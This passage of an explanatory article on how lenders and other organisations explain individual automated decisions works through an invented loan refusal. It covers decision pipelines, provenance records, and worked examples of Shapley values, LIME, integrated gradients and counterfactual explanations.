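# Explaining individual AI decisions: explanations computed from the model and explanations drawn from recorded provenance

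## What has to be explained when a model decides about one person?

Explaining an individual AI decision means giving somebody the reasons for one outcome that a computer model helped to produce, such as a refused loan, a rejected job application, or a place at a school the family did not want. A model is a program that turns facts about a person into an output, usually a score, and most such models learn to do this from past cases. The demand for explanations predates today's models. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s, already had a sizeable explanation component. Today's models are often too complex for anyone to follow by reading them, and data protection law in the EU and the UK gives people some right to know how automated decisions about them were made.

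An organisation can compute an explanation from the model by working out how the score depends on the inputs. It can also write one from records of what happened, such as which agency supplied the data, which version of the model ran, and who approved the result. The invented loan example shows why the difference matters.

A lender uses a model to predict the risk of non-payment, in percentage points. The formula is

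risk = 15 + 12D + 15L + 10DL + 5T

D is a high debt ratio (debts that are large relative to income), L is a late payment on file and T is a short credit history. Each is 1 if it applies to the applicant and 0 if it does not, so the 10DL term adds ten points only when the applicant has both a high debt ratio and a late payment. The lender's system automatically refuses applications with a risk above 50, approves those at 20 or below and sends the rest to a loan officer. All three factors apply to this applicant, so the risk is 57 and the system refuses the application. But the late payment belongs to another person with a similar name, and a mistaken match put it on the applicant's file.

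### The score and the refusal

In the loan example, the 57 is a prediction and the refusal is a decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) distinguish the two in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, because refusing someone credit is not the same as predicting that they will default. The decision also depends on the lender's costs and expected profits, and on a cut-off that someone chose. A lender may accept a fairly risky borrower if the interest rate is high enough. The limits of 50 and 20 are not in the formula, so an explanation of the formula alone leaves out part of the reason for the refusal.

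An explanation of a model's score can give a prominent place to an input that an explanation of its decision would leave out. Fernández-Loría and colleagues demonstrate this with a system that has three yes-or-no inputs and acts whenever its score, A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, reaches 1. With all three inputs present, the score is 22. Removing A₃ lowers it to 2, which is still high enough for the system to act. A₃ can never change the decision, because it adds points only when A₁ or A₂ is present, and either of those is enough without it.

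Real systems also contain more than a model and a threshold. Martens and colleagues list business rules, blacklists, whitelists and the use of several models for one decision. If a blacklist produced the refusal, analysis of the model will not explain it.

They also separate the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", which an applicant could easily confuse. Anyone with access to the system can investigate the first by changing an input and watching the output. The second is about the applicant's finances, and examining the model may not answer it, because a model can predict well from facts that accompany non-payment but don't cause it. In the loan example, the recorded late payment did affect the score, even though the record is false.

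### The decision pipeline

The decision pipeline is everything between the request and the decision: data collection and preparation, the model, the thresholds and any human review. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) extend the term to include the effects of a decision and the choices designers made before the system ran.

In *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) illustrate the early stages of a decision with a credit card application. They developed the example with a credit reference agency, a firm that keeps files on people's borrowing. The bank receives the application and asks the agency to search the applicant's history. The agency returns a report with a credit score and entries on past payments, addresses and the electoral roll. Someone, or more likely some software, has to establish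 that these entries belong to the applicant and then convert them into values the model accepts. The mistake in the loan example is the kind that can happen at this step. The model then computes its score, and thresholds determine whether the application is approved, refused or referred. Only referred applications reach a person. The applicant in the loan example scored 57 and was not referred to the loan officer, so no member of staff had occasion to check whose late payment it was.

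Some pipelines contain hardly any prediction. More than a million parents in the UK apply for school places each year. Local authorities match the parents' preferences against the ranking criteria each school sets, using semi-automated systems that may contain no learned model to analyse. A parent whose child didn't get into their first-choice school wants to know how the criteria applied to that child.

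Pipelines also run through several organisations. Singh and colleagues observe that people usually lose sight of data once the data cross a boundary between software components or between firms. In the 2026 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 53% of high-materiality AI systems (roughly, the ones that matter most to the firm) came from third parties, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, adds that only 24% of firms claimed to know their third-party systems in depth and that 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own security assurances. The figures are rough, because only about 100 firms completed the survey and they were reporting on themselves. Still, a lender that doesn't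 understand its supplier's system well will struggle to explain why it refused someone a loan.

A lender that buys an AI system is still mainly responsible for explaining its decisions, according to guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The guidance, summarised in *Explaining decisions made with AI*, places this responsibility on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the personal data. The controller has to make sure that the system it buys can produce an explanation.

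Much research on explanation has nonetheless looked only at the model. Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design*, object that proposed solutions often ignore what happens outside it, and they want explanations available at each relevant point of the pipeline. Huynh and colleagues argue that knowing which data point drove a model's recommendation may help an engineer but will seldom tell a layperson how the decision was made. The two papers share most of their authors, who build software for explanations drawn from recorded provenance and so have an interest in the conclusion. The loan example still supports their argument, because the formula and the thresholds worked exactly as the lender intended. The EU's AI Act also covers more than the model, with a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in the "decision-making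 procedure", as quoted in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026).

### One decision or the whole model

Researchers call an explanation global if it describes how a model behaves across all cases, and local if it covers one output for one person. Banks have long needed global explanations. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that regulators require a model that people can understand as a whole in many credit-scoring applications, and that a common technique is to approximate a complex model with if-then rules.

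People who can understand a model cannot necessarily understand each decision made with it. A global explanation in a sense contains all the local ones, since it covers every decision the model might make, but the methods that produce it do not aim at any particular decision. The model in the loan example fits on one line and is about as transparent as a model can be. An applicant who received that line in the post would still not know what values the lender had entered for D, L and T, or where the 1 for the late payment came from.

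A refusal letter can sensibly combine local material, about the one decision, with general material. Tsakalakis and colleagues give the example of a school refusal. The criteria that the school applied to the child have to be written up afresh for each application, while the contact details of the Office of the Schools Adjudicator are the same in every letter. Martens and colleagues warn that a single prediction can have several reasonable local explanations, which makes them look unreliable to a reader hoping for a single reason.

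### Who asks, and what they do with the answer

The person affected usually wants to act. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* mentions challenging the decision and changing one's behaviour to get a better result next time, as well as reassurance that the organisation handled the data properly. Tsakalakis and colleagues divide the goals of explanation into understanding and intervening, where intervening includes correcting the data, contesting the output and getting a human to step in. It matters which of these goals an explanation serves. If a loan applicant's file contains somebody else's late payment, learning about that error helps the applicant far more than advice on lowering a debt ratio. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people with little knowledge of AI need to know about such systems, argues that current explanations rarely meet the needs of the people affected.

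Staff need explanations for other purposes. A loan officer with a referred case has to judge how far to rely on the score, and a call-centre worker has to give a disappointed customer reasons. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) distinguishes operators who approve every output before it takes effect from operators who monitor the system and can stop it. Operators who approve outputs need a reason for each one, while those who monitor need to notice when the outputs as a whole have gone wrong. Data scientists use explanations to test and improve the model. Researchers designed most existing methods with data scientists in mind, which is probably part of why the methods suit everyone else poorly.

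Financial supervisors want to know whether a model's outputs are appropriate and whom to hold accountable if they are not. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) describe concerns ranging from discrimination against customers to banks calculating their own capital requirements with models they do not understand. They also find no agreed definition of explainability. US regulators define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD asks whether the people affected can understand how an outcome came about. A lender could therefore meet the US definition with a technical file that no customer could understand.

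Courts get involved when there is harm to remedy. For Singh and colleagues, accountability means identifying which person or organisation is responsible for an event and to whom they owe an explanation or a remedy. That may not require examining the model's internal workings. A judge in the loan example would first want to know who matched the late payment to the applicant, and whether the lender had any reason to doubt the match.

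One document will not serve all these readers. According to international guidance for insurance supervisors, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, auditors and supervisors are expected to need more technical detail than policyholders. Confidentiality is another reason to write separate documents. Tsakalakis and colleagues suggest that a lender can tell an applicant that a low credit score caused the refusal, but keep the weights behind the score for internal use.

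### Two families of explanation

A model explanation is an explanation of one output, computed from the model's inputs, outputs or internals. It may be a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it moved the prediction away from some reference. Shapley values and LIME are the best-known attribution methods. It may also be a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the inputs that would have led to a different outcome. Computing a model explanation requires the input values and the version of the model that produced the decision, which somebody must still be able to run or inspect.

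A provenance record is a stored account of the data, steps, software and people that produced a decision, and a provenance-based explanation is one that a person or a program writes from that record. An organisation can provide one only if it set up its systems to keep the record before anyone asked for an explanation. Huynh and colleagues point out that the record is typically a graph in a technical format, such as the W3C's PROV standard, which is unsuitable for a customer, so software has to pick out the relevant items and put them into sentences. From one of their sample sentences, a credit card applicant learns that an automated scoring system used the application form and a score from a credit reference agency. This is limited information, but it helps the applicant work out where to start asking questions.

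A provenance-based explanation concerns one decision, and most of it would fall under what the ICO calls "outcome-based" explanation, which includes the data used in a particular case and their sources. It could be confused with the ICO's "process-based explanation", which is evidence that an organisation governed its AI system well throughout design and use.

For the loan applicant, a model explanation can show that a late payment raised the score, but not that the payment was somebody else's, because the model received only L = 1. A provenance record could show who supplied the entry and how it was attached to this applicant, if someone recorded the matching step.

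## How does feature attribution divide a prediction among the inputs?

In the loan example, the applicant's risk is 57, while someone with none of the three risk factors would have a risk of 15. A feature attribution divides the 42-point difference among the high debt ratio (D), the late payment (L) and the short credit history (T). The short history's contribution is easy to assign because it adds 5 points whatever else is on the file. The 10DL term is harder to divide because its 10 points appear only when D and L are both present.

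Most common methods return the sum of a starting value and one number per input. Lundberg and Lee showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that six earlier methods fit this pattern, even though their inventors had derived them in quite different ways. The numbers can still differ a lot between methods. Sarpong and Commey trace many of the differences in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) to choices that users rarely see, and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions.

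### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the payoff of a joint venture among its participants. In an attribution, the inputs replace the participants and the score replaces the payoff. The calculation starts with a reference applicant whose D, L and T are all 0, switches the values one at a time to those of the real applicant, and records how much the score rises at each step. The rise from each switch can depend on the order, so the calculation averages it over every possible order.

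| Order of switching | Rise from D | Rise from L | Rise from T |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, L, T | 12 | 25 | 5 |
| D, T, L | 12 | 25 | 5 |
| T, D, L | 12 | 25 | 5 |
| L, D, T | 22 | 15 | 5 |
| L, T, D | 22 | 15 | 5 |
| T, L, D | 22 | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 17 | 20 | 5 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 57 − 15 = 42. In each order, the shared 10 points are added to the contribution of whichever of D and L comes later. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each gets 5 of the 10 points on average.

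The general formula gets the same result without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the Shapley value of input i, d is the number of inputs, and S runs over every set of the other inputs, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when only those inputs have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which the members of S come first and i comes straight after them. For the debt ratio, S can be empty, {L}, {T} or {L, T}, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The sum is 12/3 + 22/6 + 12/6 + 22/3 = 17.

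Shapley proved that only this rule has four properties, which *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) illustrates with a company that pays out its profit as salaries. The salaries add up to the profit, an employee who never contributes earns nothing, two equally productive employees earn the same, and someone who works for two companies earns the sum of the two salaries. The last property, linearity, makes the loan example easy to check because each term of the formula can be divided separately and the shares added. The 12D term goes entirely to D and the 15L term to L, and D and L split the 10DL term equally because they play the same part in it.

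Lundberg and Lee use a different but equivalent set of properties. One of them is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, that input's share must not fall. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) shows that an older shortcut for decision trees fails this test. The shortcut uses only the order in which the tree checks the inputs. In the loan example, it would give the debt ratio 12 points or 22, depending on which check came first, even though the predictions would be identical.

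The four properties are reasonable, but splitting a joint effect equally is still a convention. Nothing in the lender's formula requires assigning half of those ten points to the debt ratio.

The same arithmetic can divide the refusal instead of the score. Let v(S) be 1 if the system would refuse automatically and 0 if it would not. Starting from the applicant with no risk factors, D and L together give a score of 52, which is over the limit of 50, while D and T give 32 and L and T give 35. The system therefore refuses only when D and L are both present. D and L each have a Shapley value of ½, and T, the short history, has a value of 0 even though it raised the score, so a reader needs to know which output an attribution divides.

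### The reference applicant

The calculation needs a score for cases where some of the applicant's values are missing, but most models cannot run with blanks. Lundberg and Lee describe an early solution, training a new model for every subset of inputs, but that is slow and the result concerns a whole family of models, most of which the lender never used. The usual approach fills each gap with a value from the reference data, so "removing" the late payment means replacing L = 1 with a reference applicant's value of L.

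An attribution of this kind explains the difference between two predictions. Laberge and Pequignot give the example of why a model predicts a higher risk of stroke for person A than for person B. Choosing a different person B can change the attribution. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with somebody who also has a high debt ratio, but no late payment and a long credit history. That person's score is 27, which leaves 30 points to explain. D is 1 for both people, so switching it changes nothing in any order and its attribution is 0. The late payment now adds 15 + 10 = 25 points in every order, and the short history adds 5.

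| | D | L | T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with D = L = T = 0 (score 15) | 17 | 20 | 5 | 42 |
| Compared with D = 1, L = T = 0 (score 27) | 0 | 25 | 5 | 30 |

Debt is not among the reasons in the lower row, although the model and the applicant are the same in both rows. Both rows are correct. The upper row explains why the applicant's score is higher than that of someone with a clean file, and the lower row explains why it is higher than that of another person with large debts.

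The lender could also compare the applicant with someone it had barely approved. A person with a short history and nothing else against them scores exactly 20, the highest score that the system approves automatically. Compared with that person, the values are D 17, L 20 and T 0, so this time none of the difference is attributed to the short history.

In practice the reference is often a group. Lundberg and colleagues note that calculating the Shapley values against each member and averaging them is enough. If half the group has a clean file and the other half has only a high debt ratio, the loan applicant gets D 8.5, L 22.5 and T 5. These add up to 36, the difference between 57 and the group's average of 21.

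No theorem determines which reference is right. A comparison with approved applicants is probably best for an applicant who asks "why was I refused when others were approved?", while a data scientist looking for unusual predictions may prefer the average of everyone. A lender could also choose a comparison that keeps an awkward input out of the explanation. This is a practical problem wherever the law requires lenders to give their main reasons, as US law does. Sarpong and Commey propose that studies using attributions should report the reference and the other assumptions behind the numbers. Without the reference, readers can't tell what a figure such as "debt ratio: 17 points" is measured against.

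### Inputs that go together

Filling in missing values is harder when inputs are correlated. For instance, people with short credit histories tend to be young. If the calculation keeps an applicant's short history and has to fill in their age, it can draw the age from the whole reference group, which breaks the correlation between age and history. Researchers call this approach interventional because it sets one input directly and leaves the others unchanged. The alternative, called conditional or observational, draws the age only from people who also have short histories, which keeps the correlation.

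In the loan example, the lender's files also record whether an applicant has moved house recently (P), but the formula ignores P. Half the people in the reference group have both a short history and a recent move, half have neither, and both facts are unrelated to debts and late payments. The 5T term then contributes an average of 2.5 points, and the contribution for the applicant, who has moved recently, is 2.5 points above that average.

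If the calculation breaks the correlation between T and P, T gets all 2.5 points and P gets 0, because changing P never changes the score. If it keeps the correlation, learning that P = 1 reveals that T = 1, which raises the expected contribution from 2.5 to 5, and learning T afterwards adds nothing. In the opposite order, T accounts for the whole increase and P adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 1.25 points. The applicant would then read that moving house had counted against them, even though the formula does not include it.

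Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that keeping the correlations between inputs is a mistake. Their example is a model that copies one input and ignores a second, identical input. They were responding to Lundberg and Lee, who had defined SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), their version of Shapley values for models, by keeping correlations. Because this is difficult to compute, Lundberg and Lee approximated it by assuming that the inputs were independent, which in effect breaks the correlations. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right quantity, and that later researchers who tried to make it more exact were making it worse.

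Breaking correlations has a drawback too, because it means running the model on people who could not exist, such as somebody with a six-month credit history and a late payment from three years ago. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's scores for them may be meaningless, but the average still includes those scores.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and ranked each applicant's inputs by both kinds of Shapley value. They then set the top-ranked inputs to the average one by one, up to ten of them. The predicted odds of default fell much further when they followed the ranking that breaks correlations. This result was close to guaranteed. They used logistic regression, in which the log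 odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, and for a weighted sum the interventional Shapley value is simply

φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the input's weight, xᵢ the applicant's value and μᵢ the average. That is exactly how far the log odds fall when the input moves to its average. So the experiment confirms that the interventional values describe the model, but it doesn't show that applicants who followed them would become safer borrowers.

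Chen and colleagues also constructed an example that favours keeping correlations. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Shapley values that kept correlations recovered more of the 40 genes than those that did not, which is useful to a biologist who is interested in the genes rather than the model. Keeping correlations may also expose a proxy. In a model of five-year mortality that did not use body mass index, the index was still assigned credit through waist circumference and other inputs. A sensitive characteristic that a lender had left out of its model could show up in the same way, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler correlation checks can also find proxies.

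*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of whether to break correlations as a source of controversy. But for the loan applicant, the case for breaking them is stronger. The applicant is asking about the lender's formula, and giving credit to an input the formula doesn't use would mislead them.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) as a way to explain any model without looking inside it. LIME generates imaginary cases similar to the applicant's, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results.

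The procedure starts by describing the case as a list of parts that can be on or off, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph. It then switches off random selections of these parts, thousands of times, and records the model's output for each altered case. Every altered case gets a weight, exp(−distance²/σ²), so that those close to the original count for more. The number σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finally, LIME picks a limited number of parts and fits a weighted sum to the outputs by least squares, which means minimising

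Σ weight × (model's output − simple formula's output)²

The coefficients of the fitted formula are the explanation. Limiting the number of parts keeps the explanation short enough to read but makes it somewhat less accurate.

In a LIME-style version of the loan example, each of D, L and T keeps the applicant's value of 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise switches to 0, independently of the others. This takes care of the weighting as well, because each switched value makes a case a quarter as likely. And since the three inputs vary independently, the best-fitting coefficient for D is the average score with D = 1 minus the average score with D = 0. The late payment is present in 80% of the cases, so the difference is 12 + 10 × 0.8 = 20. For L it is 15 + 10 × 0.8 = 23, and for T it is 5. The fitted formula is

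risk ≈ 8.6 + 20D + 23L + 5T

The fit gives the applicant a score of 56.6, very close to the true 57, but gives someone with no risk factors 8.6, when the true score is 15. The coefficients therefore add up to 48 instead of the true difference of 42, because the fit doesn't have to match both scores exactly. Each coefficient is a slope that describes people similar to the applicant. Among these people, most of whom have a late payment, a high debt ratio goes with a score about 20 points higher.

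The person running the method chooses the size of the neighbourhood. With a probability of 0.95, the coefficients for D and L would be 21.5 and 24.5. With 0.5, they would be 17 and 20, which are also the Shapley values for this formula. Nothing in the model determines which pair to report.

Ribeiro and colleagues state two limits of their method. First, the parts may be unable to express what the model responds to. For example, if a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, no list of patches will reveal that. Second, the model may be so irregular, even for inputs close to the one being explained, that no weighted sum approximates it well. They suggest measuring how well the simple formula fits and showing the result to the user.

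### Computing Shapley values for a real model

The table for the loan example has six rows. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion subsets to evaluate, so for most models software has to estimate Shapley values from a sample. The plain approach draws random orders and averages the rises. Lundberg and Lee found a more economical one, Kernel SHAP, by rewriting the problem as the kind of fit that LIME performs. They proved that least squares returns the Shapley values exactly if a subset of s inputs out of d gets the weight

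(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the fit through the reference and the applicant. In the loan example the six subsets in between all have a weight of 1/3, and the fit gives 17, 20 and 5. For a large model Kernel SHAP evaluates only some of the subsets, and its answer is then approximate.

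The error can be large. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) compares Kernel SHAP with a near-exact calculation on four collections of texts. Kernel SHAP's worst error on a text was typically between 10% and 43% of that text's largest attribution, depending on the collection, and plain sampling did worse. Texts are a hard case because they have many inputs, so a loan model with a few dozen inputs would probably have smaller errors. Still, two inputs with similar attributions could easily swap ranks.

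Recent methods estimate Shapley values more accurately for the same amount of computing. Paired sampling, an established technique, evaluates the complement of every subset it draws. If it tries the applicant's D with the reference L and T, it also tries the reference D with the applicant's L and T. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proves that Shapley values depend only on the part of v that changes sign when a subset is swapped with its complement. Pairing helps because it cancels the rest of v, which would otherwise add noise. OddSHAP, the estimator introduced in the paper, fits only the sign-changing part and was the most accurate in the paper's benchmark when it could evaluate the model many times. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds joint effects such as DL to the formula that Kernel SHAP fits, and its estimates are more accurate than those of Kernel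 SHAP or random orders.

Shapley values can be computed without sampling for models made of decision trees. This matters to lenders because such models are popular for tabular data like loan applications. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs and ends at a leaf, which holds a number. A model may add up the leaf values from hundreds of trees. Because Shapley values are linear, an input's Shapley value for the whole model is the sum of its Shapley values for the individual trees.

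Laberge and Pequignot explain why one tree is quick to handle when there is a single reference person. A mixture of the applicant and the reference reaches a particular leaf only if it takes certain inputs from the applicant (a of them) and certain others from the reference (b of them). Each of the a inputs therefore gets the leaf's number times (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!, and each of the b inputs gets minus the leaf's number times a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!.

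In the loan example, a tree for the part of the formula with D and L has four leaves: 37 if both are present, 12 for D alone, 15 for L alone and 0 for neither. When the baseline is the applicant with no risk factors, the 37 leaf adds 18.5 to both D and L. The 12 leaf adds 6 to D and subtracts 6 from L, and the 15 leaf adds 7.5 to L and subtracts 7.5 from D. The algorithm therefore reaches the same totals as before, 17 for D and 20 for L, without listing any order of the inputs.

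An alternative, the path-dependent version, needs no separate reference data. When a tree splits on a missing input, this version follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Lundberg and colleagues reduced its running time from exponential in the number of inputs to proportional to the number of trees times the number of leaves times the square of the depth. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) describes it as the most widely used version, although it can give different explanations for two trees that make the same predictions. A lender that uses it still compares every applicant with the training data, possibly without realizing that it has chosen this comparison.

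Both versions have become much faster:

- With 3 million cases to explain, 5 million reference cases and 127 inputs, the algorithm that Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, describe took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor. The best earlier method needed 44 minutes.
- For the path-dependent version, Wettenstein and colleagues report speed-ups of 1.06 to 10.59 times on ordinary processors, with smaller rounding errors. They have merged the code into XGBoost, a popular library for tree models.

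The idea behind the path-dependent speed-up also connects Shapley values with the LIME-style fit. If each of the other inputs is present with probability p, the average effect of adding D in the loan example is 12 + 10p. This equals 20, the coefficient from the fit, at p = 0.8, and its average over all p from 0 to 1 is 17, the Shapley value. Wettenstein and colleagues found that for real tree models, eight well-chosen values of p are enough to calculate that average to the limit of the computer's precision.

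Lenders can now use large, carefully chosen reference groups, and attributions for tree models have no sampling error. But faster computation does not settle which reference group to use or how much a reader can learn from a correct attribution. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves that a reader can learn nothing about a decision tree's other predictions from SHAP values without knowing that the tree is fairly shallow.

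### Integrated gradients

Neural networks allow a different approach because their outputs usually change smoothly with their inputs. A model's gradient is the rate at which its output changes as each input changes slightly, and standard software computes it quickly. The gradient alone is a poor attribution. Suppose a model's risk score rises with debt until debt reaches 50% of income, then stays level. For an applicant at 80%, the gradient is zero, so debt would get no credit even though it raised the score.

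Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by adding up gradients all the way from a reference x′, which they call the baseline, to the actual input x. Their method, integrated gradients, gives input i the amount

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real case as all the inputs change together along a straight line. In the loan example, the baseline is D = L = T = 0, and all three inputs equal α along the line. The gradient for D is 12 + 10L, which equals 12 + 10α, and its integral is 12 + 5 = 17. The gradient for L is 15 + 10α, which integrates to 20. The gradient for T is always 5, so its integral is also 5.

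The results match the Shapley values because the formula is so simple. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the two methods differ. The model returns the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0), and the actual input is (1, 3). The first input is smaller along the whole line between those points, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit, while Shapley values split the credit equally. The researchers consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

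Like Shapley values, integrated gradients produces amounts that add up to F(x) − F(x′) and gives zero to any input that the model doesn't use. It also takes less computation. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations, whereas Shapley values for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels require 10,000 runs of the network for each order in which the pixels are added. However, the line from x′ to x passes through cases that may make no sense, such as half a late payment. The method is also useless for decision trees, because their output changes in jumps and the gradient is zero between them.

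The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of reference applicant does for Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image for an object-recognition network. Lending has no obvious equivalent. In the loan example, even an applicant with a perfect file has a risk of 15, and a form filled with zeros could describe a person aged 0 with no income.

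### The score and the causes of default

All these numbers describe how a model turns inputs into a score. Assigning 20 points to a late payment does not show that late payments make people default. Janzing and colleagues explain why by separating a person's true characteristics from the values entered into the program. Changing the entered values changes the output, so they cause it, regardless of what causes what among the characteristics themselves. The loan applicant's Shapley values would be exactly the same if the late payment on file were really theirs.

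Models can also rely on inputs that have nothing to do with the outcome. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages came from a discussion group about Christianity or one about atheism, and it was right on 94% of new messages from the same collection. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. The attribution was useful because it described the model and revealed that the model was bad. It would be a mistake to read an attribution as evidence that the input causes the outcome, and that mistake is much easier to make with a plausible input such as a debt ratio than with a word like "Posting".

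A high debt ratio may be associated with default because repayments take up a borrower's income, or because losing a job leads to both. In the second case, paying off a loan with help from relatives would lower the score without making the person much safer to lend to. The lender's formula and every attribution in this section would be the same in either case. To find out which is true, the lender would need an experiment or well-supported assumptions about what causes what. Sarpong and Commey note that users of attributions rarely state such assumptions, and that the assumptions hold even more rarely.

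A feature's Shapley value may not equal the change in the score if that feature alone changed. The debt ratio's value is 17, but if this applicant's debt ratio fell to normal and nothing else changed, the score would drop by 22, from 57 to 35. The numbers differ because the 17 is an average over the orders in which features can be added, and half of those orders add the debt ratio before the late payment, which is already on this applicant's file.

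## What can counterfactuals, rules and similar cases explain?

The applicant in the loan example may care less about how many points each input added than about what would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation describes such a change. With three yes-or-no inputs, there are only seven other combinations, so the lender can test them all.

| Change | New risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
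| No late payment | 32 | Review by an officer |
| Normal debt ratio | 35 | Review by an officer |
| Longer credit history | 52 | Refusal |
| No late payment, longer history | 27 | Review by an officer |
| Normal debt ratio, longer history | 30 | Review by an officer |
| No late payment, normal debt ratio | 20 | Approval |
| All three | 15 | Approval |

The lender could truthfully write that an officer would have reviewed the application if there had been no late payment on file, or if the debt ratio had been normal. Removing the late payment is therefore sufficient to avoid automatic refusal, but not necessary. For automatic approval, removing it is necessary but not sufficient, because the debt ratio must also fall. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods produce one kind of sufficient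 reason. A reader who receives one of these could easily mistake it for the only way to change the decision.

### Finding the nearest alternative

Most models have too many inputs for a lender to try every combination. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, propose searching for the alternative applicant x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

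where f is the model, x the real applicant, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance. The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the real applicant. The search raises λ in steps until the output is close enough to y′.

In the loan example, let y′ be 20 and let d be the number of inputs that change. At λ = 0.0001, the objective is 0.0001 × 37² ≈ 0.14 with no change and at least 1 with any change, so the search changes nothing. At λ = 0.001, removing the late payment gives the lowest objective, 1.14 against 1.37 for no change, but the score is still 32. At λ = 0.01, removing both the late payment and the high debt ratio gives 2, against 2.44 for removing the late payment alone, and the score reaches 20.

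Counting changes is too crude for inputs such as income and age, which come in different units. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values of input k and the middle value. A change counts as small if the input varies a lot from person to person. Adding up plain differences, rather than their squares, also favours answers that change only a few inputs. The formula needs adjusting for yes-or-no inputs, though. If most applicants have no late payment, the MAD of that input is 0 and the distance involves dividing by zero.

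The choice of distance can change the answer. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With squared differences and no scaling, the search mostly altered the grade average, because grade averages span a few points and exam scores span dozens. One student would have needed a grade average of 8.4 and another −1.6, both impossible. With the MAD formula, the grade averages stayed the same and the exam scores changed instead. For black students, the answers also changed their race to white, which showed that the network relied on race.

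Scaling by the spread of the data has its own problem, according to Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the same job, while a competitor's might make it $10,000. If an applicant could qualify with either lender by earning $8,000 more or staying in the job another year, the first lender would recommend waiting and the second would recommend earning more. Neither scale measures which option is easier for the applicant.

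Even with a fixed distance measure, there can be several counterfactuals to choose from. Two may be equally close, and a search can stop at different ones depending on where it starts. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and suggest that a varied set of counterfactuals will often help more than the nearest one.

Which answer the lender sends matters a lot to the loan applicant. Wachter and colleagues hope that counterfactuals will lead people to check their data for errors. The sentence about the late payment would do that, because the applicant would know they had never missed a payment. The sentence about the debt ratio is just as accurate, but it might lead the applicant to spend a year paying off debts while somebody else's late payment stayed on their file.

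### Changes that people can make

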